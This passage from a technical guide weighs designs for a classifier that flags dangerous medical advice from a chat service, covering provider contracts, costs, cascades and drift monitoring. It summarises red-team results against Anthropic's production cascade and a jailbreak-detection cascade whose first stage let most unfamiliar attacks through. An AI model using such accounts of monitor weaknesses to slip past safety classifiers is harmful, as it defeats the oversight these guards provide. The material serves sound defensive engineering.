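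Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts that it associated with distillation, often within two hours of a campaign starting. OpenAI may suspend a customer without notice if it considers this reasonably necessary. If the same company supplies both the labelling model and the service's chat model, a mistaken ban during labelling would also shut down the service. A second provider may not be a complete backup, because OpenAI shares warning signs with other companies.

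The team should tell the provider about the run beforehand, keep the reply, use accounts in the company's name and stay within the usage limits. Spreading the work over many accounts to avoid those limits would break OpenAI's agreement and resemble the campaigns OpenAI is trying to stop. The team should also ask the provider before having a hosted model write dangerous medical advice for the training set, since this could trigger safety filters unrelated to distillation.

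OpenAI forbids customers to send it information protected by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. This rule applies if the replies come from real conversations covered by that law. Running an open-weight teacher on the team's own machines avoids both the account risk and the transfer of patient data.

### Who controls the finished classifier

Contracts also affect what happens after launch. The table compares the designs by who can change them and who can take them away.

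| Design | Changing the policy | Freezing a version | Running it locally | What the team can inspect | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with a prompt | Rewrite the prompt | Only while the provider keeps that version | No | Its answers | Provider |
| Hosted fine-tuned model | Relabel and retrain | Only while the provider serves the base | Usually no | Its answers and the training examples | Provider |
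| Open model that reads a policy | Rewrite the policy | Yes | Yes | Weights | Team |
| Probe on the team's own chat model | Relabel and retrain | Until the chat model changes | Yes | Weights and labels | Team |
| Fine-tuned or distilled open model | Relabel and retrain | Yes | Yes | Weights and labels | Team |
| Network trained from scratch | Relabel and retrain | Yes | Yes | Weights and all training data | Team |

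Models that take a written policy as input are much easier to change than encoders. If a regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, a team using a prompted model or gpt-oss-safeguard edits one sentence of the policy and reruns the test. A team using an encoder has to find the affected training replies, correct their labels and pay for another training run.

A distilled student keeps working after its teacher becomes unavailable, but the team may need the teacher again to relabel data. A replacement would make different mistakes, and the new training set would mix both teachers' errors. The team should save every verdict, the exact prompt and the teacher's version name. If the teacher is open-weight, it can also save the weights.

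#### Silent changes

OpenAI has to notify customers when an update "materially reduces" what a service can do. A new version that is better at most tasks but flags slightly different medical advice might not require notice. The team has to check for such changes itself by repeating its regression test at regular intervals. A few changed verdicts could come from random variation in the model's answers, so the team should run the test again before concluding that an update caused them.

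OpenAI can also change the contract. It gives at least 30 days' notice of updates that it judges to have a material effect on the customer's rights, unless the law requires a faster change. A customer who accepted the terms online accepts the new ones by continuing to use the service. Updates generally don't apply to an order form that both sides signed before the notice, so a team that depends on the classifier exception has a good reason to sign one.

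#### What inspection is good for

A team that holds the weights locally can rerun last year's version of the classifier on a reply that harmed someone and show an investigator the score that version gave at the time. To do this, it has to store the threshold, calibration curve, policy and software along with the weights, because a change in any of them can change the verdict. Having the weights doesn't let anyone read the rule the model has learnt, unless the model is a word-count classifier.

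### Hosted fine-tuning and retired models

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads labelled examples, and the provider trains and runs a private version of one of its models. The customer doesn't have to manage GPUs, but the provider usually keeps the weights.

OpenAI's agreement explicitly allows customers to use output to tune models through its own fine-tuning service, and its November 2026 service terms still refer to customers' fine-tuning files. Google Cloud has sold tuning for Gemini models, and Amazon has sold it for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Each offer covers only certain base models, and a contract clause doesn't guarantee that new customers can still buy the service. The team should therefore run a small tuning job before it commits to a plan that depends on one of these services.

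Thinking Machines, an AI company that tunes open models for its customers, offers more control. Its *Service Terms of Use* allow customers to download the weights of certain open models along with the modifications they have made, so a team can later run its classifier elsewhere.

A tuned model can depend on its base model. A LoRA adapter, for example, is useless without the base model's weights. When OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, customers' fine-tuned versions stopped working too, and OpenAI told customers to tune replacements on newer models.

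The agreement offers little compensation for such a loss. If OpenAI gives notice that a service will lose functionality, an ordinary customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. Fees are generally non-refundable, but federal buyers get a proportional refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for. Neither group has a right to the tuned weights.

The team can take the training examples with it when it changes models. If the doctors' labels, the policy and the gold set are all on its own machines, the team can tune a replacement and compare it with the old model on the same replies. It needs to do both while the old model is still running, because afterwards it will have only the old model's saved verdicts.

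## What each route costs to build, run and update

Paying doctors to label data costs far more than the computing needed to train a small classifier. The budget below divides the health-advice service's first-year costs into labels, training, serving (running the classifier on every reply) and updates.

### The prices behind the budget

Two prices are assumptions. A doctor costs $150 an hour, so a two-minute label costs $5, and an engineer costs $100 an hour.

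The median advertised rent for an H100 GPU was $3.53 an hour in mid-October 2026, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The budget uses the advertised median of $3.53.

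GPU rental prices may keep rising. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January.

Hosted models charge by the token, with a discount for cached input, which is the opening part of a prompt that the provider has recently processed and can reuse. OpenAI calculates the charge this way:

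charge = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Suppose the policy takes up 1,500 tokens, the user's question and the reply together take up 300, and the verdict takes up 20. The policy comes first in every request, so the provider can cache it. OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, gives the cached price as $0.02. One verdict therefore costs

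(300 × $0.20 + 1,500 × $0.02 + 20 × $1.20) / 1,000,000 = $0.000114

or $114 per million replies. Without caching, the cost would be $384. If the model also wrote 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, it would be $474.

### A one-year budget

The gold set costs the same on every route. Two doctors each label the same 1,000 difficult replies, of which about 400 are dangerous and the rest are harmless lookalikes. The team also needs about 10,000 random replies to measure false alarms. Nearly all of these are harmless, so the doctors can read only the ones that at least one candidate classifier flags, mixed with enough unflagged ones to keep the labelling blind. If that comes to 500 replies, each read by one doctor, the gold set costs (2 × 1,000 + 500) × $5 per label = $12,500. Reading the other 9,500 would add $47,500.

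The budget compares four designs:

- **Prompted model.** GPT-5.6 Luna reads the policy and every reply, so the team needs no training labels.
- **Fine-tuned encoder.** The team trains an encoder of about 150 million parameters on 5,000 replies that doctors have labelled.
- **Distilled encoder.** The team trains the same encoder on 100,000 replies that OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol has labelled five times each. With 300 tokens of reasoning and the promotional price in the forum post, each label costs (300 × $4 + 1,500 × $0.40 + 320 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0082. Doctors check 500 of the disputed labels.
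- **Small network from scratch.** Sol labels a million replies once, because a network with random weights needs more examples. Doctors again check 500.

An open-weight teacher would cost even less. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues labelled their 97,000 prompts with Llama Guard 3, compressed to 4 bits per weight and run on one GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory. It labelled 3.4 prompts a second, so the job took 7.9 hours. Even at the H100's hourly price of $3.53, that would cost only $28. Paying doctors $5 a prompt would have cost $485,000.

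The training budget is based on an assumed 40 hours of engineering for the prompted model, and 240 hours of engineering plus 100 GPU-hours for each of the others. Pretraining the encoder as well would add at least $6,936 (1,965 × $3.53).

A million replies a day is an average of 11.6 per second. One small GPU should run the encoder at several times that rate, with a second as backup. Amazon's price for such a machine was $1.006 an hour in December 2025, according to *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The small network can run on two machines without GPUs, at the $0.25 an hour that Jeon and colleagues quote from Microsoft.

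The updates line covers 4,000 labels to monitor the classifier and the work for two policy changes. For each change, two doctors relabel 100 replies in the gold set, which costs $1,000. The prompted model then needs 10 hours of engineering, and each trained classifier needs 40 hours and new training labels.

| | Prompted Luna | Fine-tuned encoder | Distilled encoder | Small network from scratch |
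|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | $12,500 | $12,500 + 5,000 × $5 = $37,500 | $12,500 + 500,000 × $0.0082 + 500 × $5 = $19,100 | $12,500 + 1,000,000 × $0.0082 + 500 × $5 = $23,200 |
| Training | 40 × $100 = $4,000 | 240 × $100 + 100 × $3.53 = $24,353 | $24,353 | $24,353 |
| Serving | 365 × $114 = $41,610 | 2 × 8,760 × $1.006 = $17,625 | $17,625 | 2 × 8,760 × $0.25 = $4,380 |
| Updates | 4,000 × $5 + 2 × ($1,000 + 10 × $100) = $24,000 | 4,000 × $5 + 2 × ($1,000 + 500 × $5 + 40 × $100) = $35,000 | 4,000 × $5 + 2 × ($1,000 + 500,000 × $0.0082 + 40 × $100) = $38,200 | 4,000 × $5 + 2 × ($1,000 + 1,000,000 × $0.0082 + 40 × $100) = $46,400 |
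| Total | $82,110 | $114,478 | $99,278 | $98,333 |

The three trained classifiers cost about the same, given how rough the assumptions are. Prompting a model is the cheapest route only if Luna is accurate enough. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-range model, serving alone would cost $416,100.

These totals leave out the doctors who read the flags. At 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the service gets 1,899 flags a day, and at $5 each, reading them costs nearly $3.5 million a year. Halving the false alarms would save about $912,000 of that, several times the cost of any design in the table. A service that has doctors read every flag should therefore choose its classifier by accuracy, and use these budgets only to choose between classifiers that perform about equally well. False alarms could cancel the small network's savings, because in the CPU study, networks trained from random weights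 flagged about twice as many harmless prompts as DistilBERT did.

### Why published serving costs disagree

A classifier's throughput and the hourly price of its machine give its cost per million texts. Jeon and colleagues measured 244.76 texts a second for an encoder with 150 million parameters and 1.31 for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion. Their machine cost $22.03 an hour, so the costs are

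1,000,000 / 244.76 / 3,600 × $22.03 = $25

1,000,000 / 1.31 / 3,600 × $22.03 = $4,671

Other published figures are much lower. The dollar amounts below for *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* come from its throughput on one V100 GPU, at an eighth of the price of the eight-V100 machine Jeon and colleagues used.

| Source | Small classifier, per million texts | Large classifier, per million texts |
|---|---|---|
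| Jeon and colleagues | Ettin, 150 million: $25 | Llama Guard 4, 12 billion: $4,671 |
| *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) | BERT: $5 | Llama Guard 2, 8 billion: $100 |
| Prem AI | MiniGuard, 0.6 billion: $15.54 | Nvidia's guard, 8 billion: $46.93 |
| Majhi and colleagues | DeBERTa: $7.68 | Gemma, 2 billion: $13.54 |

Llama Guard 4 (first row) costs about 100 times as much as Nvidia's guard (third row), though it is only 1.5 times as large. Part of the gap may arise because Jeon and colleagues charge each model for all eight GPUs without saying how many it used. If Llama Guard 4 ran on one GPU, its cost would fall to $584.

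Batching probably explains some of the rest. A GPU is usually most efficient when it processes many texts together, but in Jeon and colleagues' test the encoder's throughput fell from 245 texts a second to 172 as the batch grew from 8 texts to 64. The software may have padded every text to the length of the longest one in the batch, which wastes computation. Prem used vLLM, a serving program designed to batch requests efficiently, and stored the weights at 8 bits, but it doesn't publish the throughput or hourly price behind its figures, so readers can't check how much each choice saved.

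Majhi and colleagues timed the models on an A100 but used the price of a machine with a smaller, slower GPU, which understates the costs. They also timed one request at a time, which overstates the costs for a busy service that could batch requests.

All these figures assume that the machine is always busy. At Prem's price, a year of the health-advice service's traffic would cost 365 × $15.54 = $5,672. The budget allows $17,625 for the encoder because the service also pays for its GPUs at night and keeps a spare. A GPU that handles 245 texts a second would use only about 5% of its capacity on the service's average traffic. To work out how many machines it needs, the team should time the classifier on the service's own replies at the busiest hour, with the software it plans to use.

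A service that runs its own chat model can avoid most of the cost of a separate guard model by building the guard into the chat model. *PGuard* (2026) describes one such guard, which raised the cost of serving text by 3.6%. Running a second large model as the guard raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the chat model alone. The built-in guard's macro-F1 was 0.848, compared with 0.840 for Qwen3Guard.

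### Cascades

If a cascade's two classifiers cost c₁ and c₂ per million replies, and the first passes on a share e, then

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

If Prem's small model reads every reply and passes 5% to the 8-billion-parameter guard, the cost is $15.54 + 0.05 × $46.93 = $17.89 per million, 62% less than running the large guard on every reply. The small model accounts for 87% of the $17.89, so a cheaper first stage would save more than sending fewer replies to the large guard.

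The second stage can also be a hosted model. GPT-5.6 Terra would cost $416,100 a year if it checked every reply, and $20,805 if it checked 5% of them.

A cascade flags a dangerous reply only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 98% of dangerous replies and the second flags 92% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.90. The team has to measure the 92% on dangerous replies that the first stage flagged. If they measure it on all dangerous replies instead, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 90%, if the two stages miss different replies, to 92%, if the second misses every reply the first misses.

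False-positive rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage sends 5% of harmless replies to the second, and the second flags 2% of those, the cascade's false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, which is the service's target. But the second stage has to achieve that 2% on the harmless replies it receives from the first, which are harder to classify than ordinary ones.

#### When the first stage is confidently wrong

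Majhi and colleagues built GuardChain, a cascade that detects jailbreaks. A filter first looks for fixed text patterns. A classifier based on word counts then decides most cases, and passes a prompt to a neural network only if the prompt scores between 0.35 and 0.65.

This arrangement missed most attacks from unfamiliar collections. The word-count classifier passed 2,307 of 3,196 attacks (72%) with high confidence, so they never reached the neural network. Adding the network raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573, whereas running the network on every prompt gave 0.981. But flagging every prompt would have given 0.985, because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. The network's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts.

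Putting the pattern filter in front of the word-count classifier also lowered F1 on familiar attacks from 0.968 to 0.909, probably because the filter could block a prompt by itself.

A safer first stage sends every reply with a risk score above a low threshold to the second stage and never blocks one by itself. The team can also send the second stage a random 1% of the replies that the first stage lets through. This can reveal kinds of dangerous replies that the first stage scores as clearly safe, and it adds about $0.47 per million replies at Prem's prices.

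#### Anthropic's production cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a cascade in use. The researchers took three steps to replace Anthropic's previous system, which had separate classifiers for prompts and replies.

The first design used a single "exchange classifier", fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, to read each reply together with the conversation. It was more robust but cost 50% more. The next design put a model about a third of the size of the main classifier in front of it, and this smaller model passed on about 10% of traffic. This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient main classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself. The small model made up about 77% of the cascade's cost.

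For the final system, they replaced the small model with a probe on Claude's own activations, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Keeping the probe's logit helps because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

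| System | Compute, relative to the previous system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the strongest result. If the previous system in the table had an overhead similar to the 23.7% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the final system adds just under 1% to the chat model's compute.

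The final system's refusal rate is 0.05%, down from 0.38% for the original system but only from 0.073% for the previous one. Both intermediate systems in the table have slightly lower refusal rates than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% on a month of real traffic, without letting the classifiers block anything.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the previous system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

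The health-advice service could copy this design if it runs its own chat model. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A probe for dangerous medical advice might send a lot of sound advice about doses to the second stage, which would raise the cost of running that stage.

### Monitoring, drift and retraining

A classifier can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the replies it classifies change. This is called drift, and it can happen when doctors start prescribing a new drug, users ask about a new diet, or the company updates the chat model. Rerunning an unchanged classifier on the gold set can't detect drift, because it gives the same texts the same scores. To detect it, the team needs new labels from current traffic.

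Doctors who read the flags already provide some labels. The team should expect about 900 correct flags and 999 false alarms a day. Chance would move each count by up to about 60 on most days, and weekly patterns will move them further. The team should track the two counts separately, because precision also changes when the base rate does. If an improved chat model gave half as much dangerous advice, precision would fall from 47% to 31% even if the classifier worked as well as before.

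The classifier's flags don't show which unsafe replies it missed. To find those, a second model can check a random 1% of the unflagged replies, or about 10,000 a day, which costs $1.14 with Luna. If this model also has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it flags about 11 replies a day for the doctors to read. These reviews account for the 4,000 monitoring labels in the budget. The second model should come from a different family than the teacher.

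At the expected recall of 90%, this check should find about 27 missed replies a month, or about 54 if recall fell to 80%. The monthly count can vary by around 10 either way by chance, so a month is long enough to notice the change. A week may not be, because the check would find only about 6 misses at 90% recall and 13 at 80%.

These measurements suggest different responses:

- If false alarms rise and misses don't, ordinary harmless traffic has probably changed. The team can raise the threshold if recall stays above the target, or retrain with recent harmless replies if it doesn't.
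- If misses rise because dangerous replies now score just under the threshold, a lower threshold may be enough. If they score as low as harmless ones, the classifier needs new examples and retraining.
- If correct flags fall and misses don't rise, the chat model is probably giving less dangerous advice, and the classifier needs no change.
- A change to the policy, or a severe miss of a kind that the training set lacks, should lead to retraining without waiting for a month of counts.

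The team should also test the classifier before releasing a new version of the chat model, because a new writing style can change the scores of both harmless and dangerous replies.

The work an update takes depends on the route.

| What changes | Prompted model | Fine-tuned on doctors' labels | Distilled | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | Edit it | Doctors relabel affected replies, then the team retrains | Edit the teacher's policy, relabel affected replies, then retrain | Same as distilled, with more replies |
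| A new kind of danger or attack | Add a definition and an example | Doctors label a few hundred examples, then the team retrains | Check that the teacher recognises it, then label examples and retrain | Same as distilled, with enough examples to learn new drug names |
| Ordinary traffic | Usually nothing | Adjust the threshold, or retrain on recent replies | Same | Same |

New attacks affect some classifiers more than others, so a team that uses a cascade should test each stage separately on a new kind of attack. In Majhi and colleagues' tests, the best word-count classifier had an F1 of 0.948 on misspelt and disguised text, compared with 0.687 for a fine-tuned Gemma. On attacks from unfamiliar sources, the word-count classifier scored 0.412 and Gemma scored 0.795.

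A prompted model can classify replies in place of an encoder that the team is retraining. If a policy change concerns a painkiller that 2% of replies mention, the service can send those 20,000 daily replies to Luna with the new policy for $2.28 a day.

### When a trained classifier repays its cost

The serving cost of a prompted model rises with every reply. A trained classifier costs more to set up, but its serving cost stays nearly flat until the traffic outgrows its machines. The break-even volume is the number of replies a day at which the two cost the same:

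replies per day = extra yearly cost of the trained classifier / (365 × cost of one prompted verdict)

The distilled encoder costs an extra $58,778 in the first year: $6,600 for training labels, $20,353 for training, $14,200 for updates and $17,625 for its machines. The next table assumes, as before, 1,500 cached tokens, 300 new tokens and a 20-token verdict. The prices for Anthropic's models come from MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026*, except for the cached-input prices, which come from Anthropic.

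| Prompted model | Price per million tokens: input, cached, output | Cost per million replies | Break-even, replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, $0.01, $0.50 | $55 | 2,930,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20, $0.02, $1.20 | $114 | 1,410,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with 300 tokens of reasoning | $0.20, $0.02, $1.20 | $474 | 340,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2, $0.10, $10 | $950 | 170,000 |
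| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2, $0.20, $12 | $1,140 | 141,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $0.20, $20 | $1,900 | 85,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4, $0.40, $20 | $2,200 | 73,000 |

The break-even point varies by a factor of 40 depending on which model is prompted, so the team first has to find the cheapest one that meets its accuracy target. Price is a poor guide to accuracy. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of models that read a written policy, GPT-5.5 had the best average score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 came close at much lower cost, both scoring just over 52%. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the cheapest frontier model in the comparison, scored nearly 50%.

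At a million replies a day, the distilled encoder would cost $17,168 more than Luna in the first year. From the second year, the team would no longer pay for the initial labels and training, so the encoder would cost $9,785 a year less than Luna. The team would recover the first-year difference about two years and nine months after the start. If Terra met the target but Luna did not, the team would recover the encoder's cost within two months.

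A price cut can make a trained classifier more expensive than prompting an existing model. Before 30 July 2026, all of Luna's prices were five times as high, and the break-even volume was about 283,000 replies a day. A team that trained a classifier that spring for a service with half a million replies a day would have expected to save money in the first year. After the cut, prompting Luna would have cost less than using the classifier, even without counting what the team had already spent on labels and training.
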